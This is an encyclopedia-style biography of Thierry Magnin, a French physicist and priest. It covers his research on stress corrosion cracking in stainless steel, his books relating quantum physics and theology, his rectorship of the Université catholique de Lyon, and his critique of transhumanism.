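# Thierry Magnin: physicist, Catholic priest and university rector

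## Doctorate and research on how metals crack

Thierry Magnin, born in 1953, is a French materials physicist and a Catholic priest of the diocese of Saint-Étienne. He took a doctorate in physics at Grenoble in 1980 and spent some twenty years studying how metals crack. He worked first at the École des Mines in Saint-Étienne, then at the Université de Lille I, where he was working by 1989, and was back in Saint-Étienne by the mid-1990s. During this time he became a priest and took a second doctorate, in theology. He served as vicar general of his diocese until 2010 and then as rector of the Université catholique de Lyon. In November 2018 the French bishops elected him secretary general of the Conférence des évêques de France, according to the communiqué of that autumn's assembly, *Une assemblée marquée par la rencontre des personnes victimes de pédophilie* (2018). He took office on 1 July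 2019 and left in 2020. He then became a deputy head of the Université Catholique de Lille, retiring in 2025.

### Grenoble, Saint-Étienne, Lille

Magnin's doctorate was a *thèse d'État*, the higher degree that France then required for a university chair. Magnin, Driver and colleagues (1984) draw on it in *Aspects microstructuraux de la déformation cyclique dans les métaux et alliages* for ways of separating the stresses that resist deformation inside a metal, and for the tendency of some crystals to need a different force in tension than in compression. Both are part of the study of fatigue, the damage repeated loading does to a metal even when no single load would break it. He had been publishing on fatigue since 1978, and in the early 1980s his address was the École des Mines de Saint-Étienne, an engineering school.

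Magnin proposed his model of corrosion cracking in *Rupture fragile des matériaux ductiles* (1989), an article from the physical metallurgy laboratory of the Université de Lille I, where he was a professor and supervised theses. In the 1992 thesis *Effet de surface cyclique*, his student Tao also thanks the materials department at Saint-Étienne, where Tao did part of the experiments, so Magnin had evidently kept his old connection there after moving to Lille. When Moussavi Torshizi (1997) defended *Ecrouissage cyclique d'aciers inoxydables austénitique, ferritique et austéno-ferritique* in Lille in April 1997, Magnin sat on the jury as a professor from Saint-Étienne. Short biographies tend to leave out Lille, and the one in the online review Plastir (2017) mentions only the Saint-Étienne post.

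### Why a ductile steel can snap

A metal is made of small crystals, called grains, in which the atoms lie in regular layers. When the metal bends permanently, layers slide over one another along the planes where the atoms are packed most closely, called slip planes. The slide spreads gradually across the plane behind a line defect called a dislocation, much as a carpet shifts a little when someone pushes a ruck across it. Moving a dislocation takes a small fraction of the force needed to shift the whole layer at once, which is why steel bends before it breaks. Glass has no ordered layers and no dislocations, so a scratch under tension spreads as a crack.

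Stainless steels of the 316 type contain chromium, nickel and a little molybdenum; 316L is the low-carbon grade. Their atoms sit at the corners of a cube and in the middle of each face, an arrangement called face-centred cubic. The slip planes cut off a corner of the cube symmetrically. Crystallographers label these planes {111} and the faces of the cube {100}.

In air, such a steel stretches by 40 per cent or more before it breaks. In a boiling solution of magnesium chloride, it can break under a steady load that it would bear in air, leaving flat facets with hardly any stretching around them. Thinning by rust cannot explain this failure, called stress corrosion cracking, because the solution removes very little metal and the break follows the crystal's geometry.

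### The early work on fatigue

Magnin came to this problem by studying fatigue. Each loading cycle moves dislocations forward and back, but they do not all return by the same route. Slip concentrates in narrow bands, which roughen the surface, and cracks start there. Tao sorts these cracks by length. Those under about 50 micrometres stay within a single grain, while longer ones, up to 500 micrometres, spread along the surface or join neighbouring cracks. Beyond 500 micrometres, cracks grow inward and the metal's strength drops fast.

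With J. H. Driver, a colleague at Saint-Étienne, Magnin studied iron alloys with a body-centred cubic structure, in which atoms sit at the corners and centre of a cube. In *Low-Cycle Fatigue Damage Mechanisms in Body-Centered-Cubic Materials*, Magnin and Driver (1982) strained two very pure alloys back and forth at room temperature, one of iron with 3 per cent silicon and the other of iron with 26 per cent chromium and 1 per cent molybdenum. They tested both single crystals and many-grained metal. The strain rate determined where cracks began. Above about 0.1 per cent per second, the crystals resisted more in one direction than in the other and slowly changed shape. In many-grained samples, each grain distorted differently, and cracks opened along the boundaries between grains. At low rates, slip concentrated in persistent bands, cracks ran through the grains, and the metal failed sooner.

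The cause is the screw dislocations, whose lines run parallel to the direction of slip. In a body-centred crystal, the core of a screw dislocation spreads over several planes and sticks until the heat of the lattice frees it. At high strain rates there is little time for this to happen. Magnin and colleagues photographed the difference in iron-chromium crystals after ten cycles of equal size. At a strain rate of 2 per cent per second, they found long, rigid screw dislocations with a few scattered tangles. At a rate a thousand times lower, they found many more dislocations, which were curved, and the tangles had already lined up. The one-way distortion in a single cycle is typically between one part in ten thousand and one in a thousand, but over many cycles it turns a round bar oval.

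Magnin's later research kept the method of this earlier work, which was to find where slip collects and infer from that where the crack will form, although none of the earlier work involved corrosion.

### The corrosion-enhanced plasticity model

In metallurgy, plasticity means permanent deformation. Oddly, in Magnin's model, more of it produces a brittle break. *Improvement of Stress Corrosion Cracking (SCC) Resistance by Cyclic Pre-Straining*, by De Curiere, Bayle and Magnin, summarizes the mechanism at the crack tip. The steps, including how the crack starts, are as follows.

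1. Stainless steel owes its resistance to a thin film of oxide. Slip breaks the film where a band meets the surface, and the liquid dissolves the bare metal along the slip line.
2. The reactions produce hydrogen atoms and vacancies, which are empty places in the lattice. Both diffuse a short way into the metal ahead of the tip, and within that distance dislocations move more easily. The tip is now softer than its surroundings.
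3. Beyond the reach of the hydrogen and vacancies lies metal that the pull has already hardened. Dislocations run through the soft zone, reach its edge and stop. More arrive behind them and form a queue, or pile-up.
4. Stress climbs at the head of the queue and hydrogen gathers there too, until the metal gives way locally and a microcrack opens.
5. The new crack exposes fresh metal to the liquid, and the process starts again from the new tip.

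The fourth step depends on the force that a queue of dislocations can exert. Let τ be the shear stress driving the dislocations, *b* the distance each one shifts the crystal, and *n* the number in the queue. If the whole queue moves forward by a small distance δ, the applied stress does work τ*b*δ per unit length on each dislocation, or *n*τ*b*δ in total. The forces between the dislocations cancel, and only the first one presses on the obstacle, so the stress σ at that point must satisfy σ*b*δ = *n*τ*b*δ, which gives σ = *n*τ. Twenty dislocations under 50 megapascals therefore produce about 1,000 megapascals at the head of the queue.

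The textbook estimate of the length of such a queue is *n*μ*b*/[π(1 − ν)τ], where μ is the metal's stiffness in shear and ν measures how much it narrows when stretched. With round values for steel (80,000 megapascals, 0.3, and a quarter of a nanometre for *b*), the twenty dislocations take up between three and four micrometres. If the driving stress doubles, ten dislocations produce the same peak stress in a quarter of the space. The model therefore naturally gives a crack that advances in jumps of about a micrometre. But a stress of 1,000 megapascals is far below the 20,000 or so needed to pull perfect steel apart, so the pile-up can't break the metal without the concentration of stress at the crack tip, and probably the hydrogen as well.

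Magnin gathered the research into a six-chapter volume, *Advances in Corrosion-Deformation Interactions*, which appeared in the series *Materials Science Forum*. It begins with the limits of the older approaches, then covers the evidence on local corrosion and slip. The fifth chapter, *SCC and CF Modellings Based on Corrosion-Deformation Interactions* (Magnin, 1996), sets out the models, and the book ends with numerical work. "CF" stands for corrosion fatigue, cracking under repeated load in a corrosive liquid, which Magnin wanted to explain in the same terms as stress corrosion cracking ("SCC"). RelBib's library record for the theologian, *Magnin, Thierry 1953-*, cites this book alongside *Entre science et religion*.

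### Testing the model

In 1990 Magnin published experiments on 316 steel in magnesium chloride at 153°C, with no external voltage applied to the metal. The abstract, listed under *T. Magnin* in the research catalogue FIT FORTHEM, reports cracks through the grains in both smooth and pre-cracked specimens. He described the fracture as a mixture of tiny cleavages, mainly on {100} planes, and tiny shears on {111} planes. This posed a difficulty for a theory based on dislocation pile-ups, because dislocations in this steel pile up on {111} planes, and a break along {100} planes could just as well be ordinary cleavage.

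Tests on single crystals cleared up much of the difficulty. *Nouveaux éléments en faveur du modèle d'interaction corrosion* (1995) reports bending tests and slow tensile tests on crystals of 316L. Under close examination, fractures that followed a {100} or {110} plane on average proved to consist of small {111} facets in a zigzag. The directions perpendicular to two slip planes, (1, 1, 1) and (1, −1, −1), add up to (2, 0, 0), which is perpendicular to a cube face. Similarly, (1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, −1) add up to (2, 2, 0), which is perpendicular to a {110} plane. A crack that keeps switching between two slip planes therefore looks like a flat cleavage at low magnification. The cracks also started inside slip bands, where the liquid had dissolved the metal along the slip lines, as the model requires.

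Magnin (1996), in *The Corrosion-Enhanced Plasticity Model for Stress-Corrosion Cracking in Ductile FCC Alloys*, reported the zigzag again in slowly strained crystals and quantified the softening. The steel became easier to deform when loaded back and forth in the corrosive solution. He also described the conditions under which hydrogen enters the metal, and concluded that the surface must first have critical defects.

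The softening is the most important of these results and also the hardest to interpret. The experimenters measured it on whole specimens, but the model depends on softening in a zone of a few micrometres at a crack tip. The experimenters attributed it to vacancies in 1995, and de Curiere and colleagues attributed it some years later to hydrogen and vacancies together. A solid film on a metal's surface can also alter the stress at which the metal deforms, so a liquid that strips the film may change the measurement without changing the metal underneath. Tao devoted the central part of the thesis to the effect of such films, and also ran fatigue tests on nickel alloys and steels to check whether dissolution softens the surface. These tests suggest that Magnin's laboratory thought the point needed proof.

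Simulation made it possible to study cracking at the micrometre scale. Magnin included a first calculation in his 1996 review of the experiments, *Stress-Corrosion Cracking Mechanisms in Ductile FCC Materials*, and the Saint-Étienne group gave a fuller account in *Interactions fissure-dislocations en corrosion sous contrainte* (1997). The group followed individual dislocations near a crack tip, computed the elastic forces on each one from the crack, its free surfaces and the other dislocations, and then added the effects of hydrogen and vacancies. In the simulation, a pile-up of dislocations formed and moved forward with the diffusion front. This shows that the mechanism is mechanically consistent, but it is weaker evidence that real cracks work this way, because the calculation assumed the softening.

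De Curiere and colleagues tried to put the theory to practical use. They loaded samples of 316L back and forth in air, then stretched them in magnesium chloride at 117°C, so slowly that 10 per cent elongation took nearly three days. Ten or thirty loading cycles made cracks appear earlier. Fifty cycles, enough for the metal to stop hardening, delayed the cracks and, the team estimated, slowed their growth. The slip bands were 15 micrometres apart after ten cycles and about one micrometre apart after fifty.

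In the model, cracks grow more slowly in fully cycled metal because its settled arrangement of dislocations is a weak obstacle, so less stress builds up in the queue. But the authors explain the delay at the start mostly by electrochemistry, since the closely spaced bands seemed to hinder the reaction that consumes electrons at the surface. They inferred the slower growth from the stresses the samples carried, and asked for direct measurements to confirm it. The treatment looks promising for engineers, but it tests the pile-up mechanism only indirectly.

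### Rivals and reception

In 1989 Magnin had contrasted his proposal with four recent models whose mechanisms, he argued, conflicted. In film-induced cleavage, a thin brittle layer forms at the crack tip and breaks, and the crack leaves the layer fast enough to continue some way into the ductile metal. This explains well why some cracks advance in jumps, particularly in alloys such as brass that lose one of their metals to the liquid and keep a porous surface layer. It explains less clearly why a tough steel would not stop the crack at once. In adsorption models, atoms from the liquid attach to the stretched bonds at the tip and weaken them. This helps explain why one liquid cracks a given metal and another does not, but the models need further assumptions to explain why cracks jump or zigzag.

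In the surface mobility model, atoms migrate along the crack's surface away from the stressed tip, so the crack grows atom by atom. The model ties the speed of cracking to temperature and to the compounds that form on the surface, but it predicts steady growth and gives no particular role to slip planes. The proposal closest to Magnin's idea was that dissolution injects vacancies into the metal. He kept the vacancies and added dislocations that pile up against an obstacle.

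That addition lets his model account for the facets and the jumps together. But the model relies on a long chain of steps, each involving quantities that are hard to measure at a crack tip: the depth of the soft zone, the strength of the obstacle, the amount of hydrogen. Other metallurgists in the 1990s also came to think that these fractures look brittle to the naked eye but involve intense local slip. Some of them, however, proposed that vacancies help create new dislocations near the surface, whereas Magnin proposed that they free existing ones.

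Specialists still do not agree on a mechanism, and Magnin's remains one serious proposal among several. Recent modelling work usually sorts the candidates into those in which dissolution drives the crack forward and those in which hydrogen does. Magnin's fits neither group neatly, because dissolution begins each step and hydrogen helps to finish it. Rankless' *T. Magnin*, a page of statistics from the open database OpenAlex, lists 65 papers by him and about 2,200 citations, some 1,700 of them from papers in the index. Forty-one of his papers concern corrosion and hydrogen embrittlement.

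In 2021 inspectors found defects near the welds of safety-injection pipes at Civaux 1, a French nuclear reactor. In *IGSCC initiation and crack growth models for cold worked stainless steels*, Couvant, Badyka and colleagues identify them as stress corrosion cracks. The pipes were made of 316L, the steel Magnin had tested, but the cracks ran entirely between the metal's grains. Magnin intended his model to cover that kind of fracture too, yet his clearest evidence comes from single crystals, which have no grain boundaries. In *corrosion scene investigation*, EDF, which runs Civaux 1 and a second reactor, Penly 1, points to hardening by deformation and to tension in the pipes at both. It has developed a physics-based engineering model to replace the empirical rules it had used to predict such cracks.

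## Ordination, theology and the first books on science and faith

Magnin was a priest by 1995. That year the publisher Nouvelle Cité brought out his *Quel Dieu pour un monde scientifique* and introduced him as a priest, a professor of physics at the state university in Lille and a visiting professor at the city's faculty of theology. The year of his ordination is uncertain. The Conférence des évêques de France named his diocese and his post in Lyon when it announced his election in 2018, and RelBib lists him as a physicist and theologian, but neither source gives the date of his ordination or the year, university or subject of his theology doctorate. His main Church post before Lyon was vicar general, the bishop's deputy in running the diocese.

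Magnin therefore did some of his best-known metallurgy, including the 1996 papers on his corrosion model, as a priest. Other French priests also worked in laboratories. Gagnon describes one of them, Philippe Deterre, as a priest of the Mission de France, which sends priests into ordinary jobs. Deterre chose to exercise his ministry as a researcher at INSERM, the national institute for medical research. Magnin belonged to a diocese, and he taught theology as well as physics. The Diocèse de Saint-Étienne's *La Lettre* (2025) still lists him as "physicien et théologien".

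According to Magnin, physics and theology share a way of working. Physicists and theologians both pursue something they cannot fully describe, and he thinks each can recognise the other's attitude to research. He doesn't apply the results of one field to the other, or base the argument on his own branch of physics. The limits that interest him as a theologian come from quantum physics and cosmology, and he holds that no instrument will remove them. The pile-up of dislocations at a crack tip, a problem from his own branch, belongs to classical mechanics, and better instruments might one day measure its unknown quantities.

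### Teaching and the circle around Nicolescu

The 120-page book *Quel Dieu pour un monde scientifique* gives the best idea of what Magnin was teaching in Lille. He began with meaning rather than ethics, a common starting point for books on science and faith. He argued that the discoveries of twentieth-century science, and the questions it left open, had led some scientists to consider God as a hypothesis, and he compared their views with Christian belief. He then drew analogies between how scientists and theologians work. He wanted to avoid concordism, the habit of matching scientific results to passages of scripture as if one confirmed the other.

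Outside Lille, in 2009 Magnin was on the editorial board of *Transdisciplinarity in Science and Religion*, a series published in Bucharest with money from the John Templeton Foundation, and by 2017 he was on that of *Connaître*, a French journal on faith and scientific culture. He also examined theology theses, including Belambo Bedji's *La réception de la théorie de l'évolution dans la théologie catholique* (2013), defended in Strasbourg, which traced how the Church's teaching authority and three French theologians had dealt with Darwin.

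The director of the Bucharest series was Basarab Nicolescu, a Romanian-born physicist in Paris and the main theorist of what he calls transdisciplinarity. In *De l'interdisciplinarité*, Nicolescu (2011) called for bridges between technoscientific and spiritual culture, and asked whether the assumption that reality has only one level stood in the way. He defines a level of reality as a set of systems that obey the same general laws. Two levels differ when laws and basic concepts break down between them, as he thinks they do between the quantum world and the world of everyday objects. In 1998 Magnin wrote a chapter on levels of reality with Nicolescu and two others, and published his book *Entre science et religion* with Éditions du Rocher.

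The idea of levels is useful in a dialogue with theology because, if reality has several levels and no science covers them all, a physicist has no grounds for treating physics as the whole account. But many physicists see no break between the quantum and everyday levels. They think the same laws apply to both, and that large objects look classical because constant disturbance from their surroundings suppresses the quantum effects. Even if Nicolescu is right about the break, the existence of another level of nature would not show that anything exists beyond nature.

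### Incompleteness in quantum physics

Magnin's later books centre on incompleteness, his word for the limits that scientists and theologians each meet in their search for knowledge. Lethielleux published the main one, *L'expérience de l'incomplétude: Le scientifique et le théologien en quête d'Origine*, in 2011. Magnin summarises the idea in an English paper, *Non-separability, complexity and Creation by relationships*, where he writes that quantum physicists experience "a kind of incompleteness with respect to reality", close to the one that Immanuel Kant described. Kant held that people know things only as they appear under the human forms of space, time and cause, not as they are in themselves.

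When Magnin interviewed him in Paris on 30 September 2009, the French physicist Bernard d'Espagnat explained how quantum physics supports Kant, even though no theory predicts experiments better. In *Physique et réalité* (2009), d'Espagnat tells Magnin that classical physics describes, while quantum physics predicts. Newton's equations can be read as describing planets that exist whether or not anyone observes them. Quantum equations give the probabilities of what an observer will find, and attempts to read them as describing objects located in space face serious difficulties.

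The trouble is clearest with two particles that have collided. Billiard balls remain separate objects after a collision. In quantum theory, each particle begins with its own wave function, from which physicists calculate the probabilities of measurement results, but after the collision the pair usually has only one, however far apart the particles travel. Physicists call this non-separability, or entanglement. For two decades after the war, most of them thought it was a philosophical puzzle with no consequences for experiment. In 1964 John Bell, d'Espagnat's neighbour at CERN, found a way to test it.

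The version that laboratories generally use needs only simple arithmetic. Two experimenters each receive one particle from a pair, choose one of two measurements, and record +1 or −1. Suppose that each particle carries its answers with it and that the choice made at one end has no effect at the other. Call the first particle's two answers *A* and *A*′ and the second's *B* and *B*′. Now consider

*A*(*B* + *B*′) + *A*′(*B* − *B*′).

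If *B* and *B*′ are equal, the second bracket is zero and the first is +2 or −2. If they differ, the first is zero and the second is +2 or −2. The total is always +2 or −2, so its average over many pairs must lie between those two numbers. Quantum theory allows averages as high as 2√2, about 2.83. In 1982 Alain Aspect and his team in France measured about 2.70.

D'Espagnat concluded that no theory can be correct if it holds both that objects have their properties independently of observers and that distant objects do not influence one another. Entangled particles still can't carry a message faster than light. He went further and gave up the idea that science describes reality in itself, but he still believed that such a reality exists. He told Magnin that experiments sometimes refute elegant theories, so something outside the mind must be resisting them, and that nobody can think without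 first existing. He called this reality "le réel voilé", veiled reality, and suspected that a few features of physics, such as its fundamental constants, might correspond to it.

The word incompleteness also recalls Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem, although Magnin argues from quantum physics and Kant in the English paper. The theorem concerns formal systems, which are lists of axioms with mechanical rules of proof. If such a system is consistent and strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, its language contains a statement that the system can neither prove nor refute. Roughly, Gödel built a sentence that amounts to "this sentence has no proof in the system". If the system proved the sentence, it would prove a falsehood, so the sentence has no proof and is therefore true. Adding it as an axiom produces a larger system with an unprovable sentence of its own.

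Nicolescu has used the theorem as a model for his levels of reality, none of which is complete in itself, but this use is metaphorical. The theorem concerns proofs from a fixed set of axioms, and it does not apply to some quite rich systems, including the elementary algebra of the real numbers. It has no bearing on what a physicist can measure or on God.

### The Big Bang and Genesis

Magnin found a second case in cosmology. Physicists can trace the expansion of the universe back to a hot, dense state nearly fourteen billion years ago, but to describe the first 10⁻⁴³ seconds or so they would need a theory that combines gravity with quantum physics, and they have not agreed on one. In *Le physicien devant la question de l'origine aujourd'hui*, Magnin (2017) distinguishes the beginnings, which physicists can approach, from the Origin, which he capitalizes and thinks they can never reach. He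 regards this incompleteness as an opportunity for reason, because it confronts the physicist with mystery and so becomes "the very condition of knowledge".

The distinction is sound, though it depends little on the missing theory. If physicists found a law covering the first instant, or showed that there was no first instant, someone could still ask why there is a universe for the law to describe. Christian theologians have long understood creation as the world's dependence on God at every moment. Thomas Aquinas thought that reason alone could not prove that the world had a beginning. On this view, the Big Bang neither contradicts nor confirms Genesis.

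Georges Lemaître, the Belgian priest and physicist who first proposed that the universe expanded from a single dense state, defended the same separation. When Pope Pius XII cited the new cosmology in 1951 as support for the doctrine of creation, Lemaître was dismayed, because a scientific theory may turn out to be wrong. Magnin's separation is less strict. He keeps the Origin out of physics, but he wants theologians to find meaning in the physicist's failure to reach it.

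### From limits to dialogue

Magnin moves from physics to theology through the apophatic way, or negative theology, whose classic author wrote around the year 500 under the name of Denys the Areopagite. A believer who calls God good must add that God is not good as a meal or a neighbour is good, and that every other word also falls short. Theologians learn something about God by finding out how their statements fail. Magnin sees the same discipline in the physicist who uses the quantum equations very successfully and accepts that they do not picture reality in itself. He calls these shared attitudes "epistemological mediations", meaning that physicists and theologians can each start from their experience of knowing, and its limits, without first agreeing about God or matter.

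In this form the argument is modest, because a physicist and a theologian can compare how they work without the physicist having to believe anything. Others made similar comparisons. *La notion scientifique de complémentarité et l'objectivité du discours* (2003) begins with the observation that theologians and scientists both speak of realities outside everyday experience, so both must explain in what sense their statements are objective.

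Deterre (1994), the priest at INSERM, had already questioned this kind of project, though he was not writing about Magnin. He observed that some authors used the paradoxes of quantum mechanics to give God another chance. He thought it was irrelevant whether science leaves room for God, because the scientific method does not address religious questions and theologians no longer read the creation stories as information about how the world began. He also objected to justifying God only by temporary gaps in scientific knowledge.

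Magnin has a partial answer to the last objection. A gap closes when somebody makes the missing discovery, but he is describing a limit that he believes is permanent. However, Bell's theorem and Aspect's experiment rule out one kind of realism but not others, including theories in which particles have definite positions and influence one another at a distance. D'Espagnat admitted to Magnin that the difficulties of a realist reading might not be insoluble, and that many scientists did not share his view. The physicist's incompleteness is therefore one respectable interpretation of quantum theory among several.

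Even if physics can never reach ultimate reality, it does not follow that theology can, or that ultimate reality is anything a Christian would worship. Kant, whom Magnin cites for this limit, applied it to theology too and denied that theoretical reason could know God. D'Espagnat held only that science could not rule out that other activities of the mind give faint glimpses of the real, and he put music and poetry on the same footing as spirituality. He compared his contribution to a flying buttress for the Church's teaching, useful to people who are still searching, but this comparison assumes that the teaching already has other support.

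The comparison is also uneven. Physicists found their limit late, through calculation and experiment, and can use equations to locate it precisely, whereas theologians hold that God exceeds all concepts because of what they already believe about God. Experiments can refute a wrong theory in physics, but Magnin's analogy includes no equivalent test for theology.

A similar book by the Belgian logician André Thayse reaches a different conclusion. Radermakers (2017), in *Physique quantique et Cantique au Créateur*, reports that Thayse also starts from quantum physics and veiled reality, but uses them to reject the old argument for God as first cause. Radermakers, a Jesuit, welcomes the book and recalls that analogy in theology marks the distance between God and human knowledge of God, while keeping a minimum of meaning in what believers say. Magnin's comparison between two ways of working is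 a looser kind of analogy, which can make a conversation easier but doesn't support anything either side says about God.

In the English paper Magnin goes further and tries to connect non-separability with the doctrine of the Trinity, in which Father, Son and Spirit are one God and differ only in their relations. On this view, a God who is relation creates a world of relations, and physicists now find that particles cannot always be described one by one. The argument compares what physicists and theologians each assert, so it comes closer to the concordism that Magnin wanted to avoid in 1995. Entanglement is a statistical link between measurements, and nothing in it resembles the love or self-giving that Christians mean by relation in God. The doctrine also took shape in the fourth century, and theologians would have no reason to revise it if physicists replaced quantum theory.

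## Rector in Lyon and the book on the augmented human

Magnin was rector of the Université catholique de Lyon from 2011, the year his main book on incompleteness appeared, to 2019. During those years he shifted his focus from the limits of what physicists can know to the ethics of engineering living things, and eventually human beings.

### A Catholic university and its rector

French law reserves the word "university" for public institutions, and the state controls national degrees. A Catholic university is therefore a private body that uses the word only as a trade name. The Catholic institute in Paris lists five, in Angers, Lille, Lyon, Paris and Toulouse (ICP, 2022). Each depends on a non-profit association (UCLy, 2022). UCLy is the everyday name of the Lyon university, whose legal name is Institut catholique de Lyon.

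In Lyon the association consists of the bishops of 23 dioceses and up to fifteen elected members, mostly from business. It owns the buildings, employs the staff and approves the budget. Its general assembly elects the rector after a first vote inside the university, according to the *Rapport d'évaluation d'UCLy* (2020) by Hcéres, the state agency that evaluates French higher education. The rector represents the university, directs its teaching and research, appoints lecturers and sets each department's spending limit. The university awards degrees in theology and philosophy on the authority of the Holy See. For most other degrees it needs an agreement with a public university, so the rector depends heavily on the goodwill of neighbouring public universities, which are also competitors.

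Magnin succeeded the biblical scholar Michel Quesnel as rector. In a 2012 letter, he set out plans for more master's degrees, stronger research and closer ties with employers. Olivier Artus, who replaced him in 2019, had sat on the expert panel that inspected the university in 2015.

### From prison to campus

The largest project of those years was a new campus in the former Saint-Paul prison, beside Perrache railway station. Magnin inherited the plan, which the state chose in November 2010 according to UCLy's *Our history*. His task was to pay for the building, finish it and move in. In a foreword to the press file (UCLy, 2015), he placed the campus in the tradition of Lyon's social Catholicism (the Church's work on labour and poverty) and promised to preserve the memory of the prisoners. At the opening in September 2015, he spoke of "transforming a place of confinement into a space of freedom"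 (UCLy, *Saint-Paul campus in Lyon*). The campus covers 36,000 square metres. The neighbouring Saint-Joseph site has 65 social housing units and 25 homes for elderly or vulnerable people.

The work cost 80 million euros. According to Hcéres' *Rapport d'évaluation de l’Institut Catholique de Lyon* (2015), the university sold property for 40 million, local authorities contributed 9 million and a fund-raising campaign brought in 8.5 million. Loans covered the rest. The university agreed to repay 1.3 million a year for fifteen years and half a million a year for five more, or 22 million in all. Its annual budget was then 30 million, and its accounts were in deficit from 2016. The deficit was shrinking when Magnin left, and the university expected to break even in 2021–22.

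UCLy's *Conférence de presse de rentrée* (2016) puts enrolment at about 11,000 students. The evaluators counted 6,400 in 2013–14, after growth of 25 per cent in a few years. In 2018–19 they counted 5,500, plus 4,000 people who attended courses as auditors. The university's figure probably includes the auditors, and the two official counts may not use the same categories, so it is unclear from them whether enrolment rose or fell over the whole period. Between 2014 and 2019 the number of lecturers who also did research rose from 76 to 108, and their articles in peer-reviewed journals from 93 to 226. In 2016 Magnin created the post of vice-rector for research, and the state recognised the university as a private institution serving the general interest.

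The 2015 evaluators praised the help students received and the links with employers, but criticised how Magnin divided the money. Each unit submitted a three-year plan, and the rector made the final decision by criteria the panel found unclear. The panel also could not get precise information on how he redistributed surplus funds. Representatives of Lyon's public universities told the panel that prejudice against a Catholic institution existed, but also that UCLy sometimes brought them projects it had drawn up alone, which they refused. In his signed reply, Magnin accepted that growth called for more formal procedures and better internal communication, but he did not address the complaint about his budget decisions. The 2020 panel still found the organisation complex. By then, Artus's team had merged all the research into a single unit.

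### Biotechnology and medical data

In 2013 Magnin published *Les nouvelles biotechnologies en question* (Salvator), which examines the technosciences, fields that join research to engineering. The clearest example is synthetic biology, whose practitioners design DNA and build it from chemicals, as engineers do with circuits. In 2010 the American biologist Craig Venter and his team built the whole genome of one bacterium this way and put it into a cell of another species, which then grew and divided, controlled by the new genome. Magnin later cited the book on how such work combines biology with nanotechnology and computing.

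Computing also led him to medicine. In 2017 he and Mathieu Guillermin, who holds a doctorate in physics and philosophy and teaches in Lyon, published "Big Data for Biomedical Research and Personalised Medicine" in the journal *Human and Social Studies*. Guillermin had already written about d'Espagnat's veiled reality. In September 2018 the two spoke on ethics at the closing conference of MetaCardis, a European project on gut bacteria and heart disease. UCLy's page *Mathieu Guillermin* lists the paper and the talk, along with a shorter article on privacy.

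The subtitle of the 2017 article announces a joint analysis of knowledge and ethics, and a simple calculation shows why the two belong together. Suppose a disease affects one person in a hundred, and a program classifies nine out of ten people correctly, whether they are ill or healthy. Among 1,000 people, it will find nine of the ten who are ill but also flag 99 of the 990 who are healthy, so a patient with a positive result has only about one chance in twelve of being ill. A doctor who doesn't know this may frighten or treat the wrong people, even if everyone involved has honest intentions. Magnin wanted doctors practising personalised medicine to use large data sets within a view of the whole person, body, mind and spirit, as he thought palliative care staff already did.

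### The argument against the invulnerable cyborg

Albin Michel published Magnin's *Penser l'humain au temps de l'homme augmenté*, a book of some 300 pages, in 2017. Open Library gives its subtitle as "Face aux défis du transhumanisme", referring to a movement that seeks to use technology to take human beings beyond their present biological limits. In September 2017, Magnin restated the book's main points in *Prendre soin de l’humain « robuste et vulnérable » au temps des technosciences*, written for the review *Plastir*.

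Magnin begins with the engineering approach of synthetic biologists, who simplify a living thing to rebuild, control and use it, choosing the functions that matter and trying to get the most out of them. He finds this reasonable for bacteria, though simplifying even a bacterium has proved difficult. In 2016 Venter's group reduced a bacterial genome to 473 genes, close to the fewest the cell needed to live and divide in the laboratory, and did not know what 149 of them did.

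His second premise is that transhumanists view human beings as an engineer would, as sets of functions to improve. Some hope to copy the mind into a machine and discard the body. Magnin relies on the French philosopher Jean-Michel Besnier, who argued in 2012 that people were consenting to become "simplified" and ought to rebel. Magnin adds that noble talk of therapy often hides a wish to use and dominate living things, which commercial interests reinforce. He supports this claim about other people's motives with few examples. They include Ray Kurzweil and Terry Grossman's book on living long enough to live forever, and a British company, Cyborg Nest, that sold an electronic sense of north under the slogan "design your evolution". These are real transhumanist ambitions, but people who want a better memory need not share them.

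Meanwhile, he argues, biologists have been finding that living things are more complicated than the engineer's model. His first example is epigenetics, the study of chemical marks that help switch genes on or off without changing the DNA sequence. Food, exercise and stress can alter some of these marks. Six decades after the Dutch famine of 1944–45, people whose mothers had been in early pregnancy during it had fewer marks on one growth gene than their siblings. His second example is the brain, which forms and removes connections between neurons as a person learns. Experience therefore changes biology as well as being shaped by it.

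Magnin goes too far when he adds that, through epigenetics as well as upbringing, what people pass on to their children is partly the result of their own behaviour. In mammals, most epigenetic marks disappear in the cells that become eggs and sperm, and again in the early embryo. Researchers have found inherited marks in plants and worms, but the evidence in humans is weak. Magnin doesn't need this claim for his argument, which requires only that a person's life affects how that person's genes and brain work.

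The fourth premise contains the book's central idea. Magnin defines robustness as a living being's power to stay the same under disturbance, and vulnerability as its openness to being changed by its surroundings. He says explicitly that by vulnerability he does not mean weakness caused by illness. An organism with too little robustness falls apart, and one with too much cannot adapt. Life depends on a moving balance between robustness and vulnerability. Biologists call this balance plasticity, a word metallurgists use in a different sense. Magnin, who had spent years as a physicist making stainless steel crack, concludes that the transhumanists' "stainless cyborg" would be less and less alive, and less and less human.

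### Repaired and augmented humans

Magnin contrasts the repaired human, whose lost function technology restores, with the augmented human, a healthy person whose abilities technology enhances. He welcomes repair, and his examples include a bionic arm that the wearer's brain controls directly and a cochlear implant, which turns sound into electrical signals for a deaf person's auditory nerve. He also praises a vest, presented by the neuroscientist David Eagleman, that translates speech into vibrations on the skin that deaf people can learn to understand.

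Magnin writes that people have long wanted to raise human abilities and that this wish is not necessarily bad. He is prepared to welcome sharper sight and hearing, a better sense of direction, stronger immune defences, and even a larger memory and a greater capacity to handle data. A boundary between ordinary and augmented humans would be difficult to defend in any case. Derian, in *L'homme augmenté existe déjà*, asks for a definition of the augmented human before any forecast, and on the widest definition such people already exist. A vaccine, for instance, gives a healthy person a resistance that nobody is born with.

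Magnin cares about how and why people use a device. He thinks someone must check its risks and keep checking them, and that the user needs psychological support to make the new ability part of their life. The change should also strengthen what he calls, after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, the power to be oneself, and the economy should not limit access to a few people. The example of a student who stimulates their brain and memory before an exam shows how these conditions work. Magnin reports that some people think this could help in certain circumstances, and he doesn't forbid it. But he says that passing an exam also takes judgement and self-possession, much as astronauts train their minds to deal with the unexpected and athletes need self-control as well as strength.

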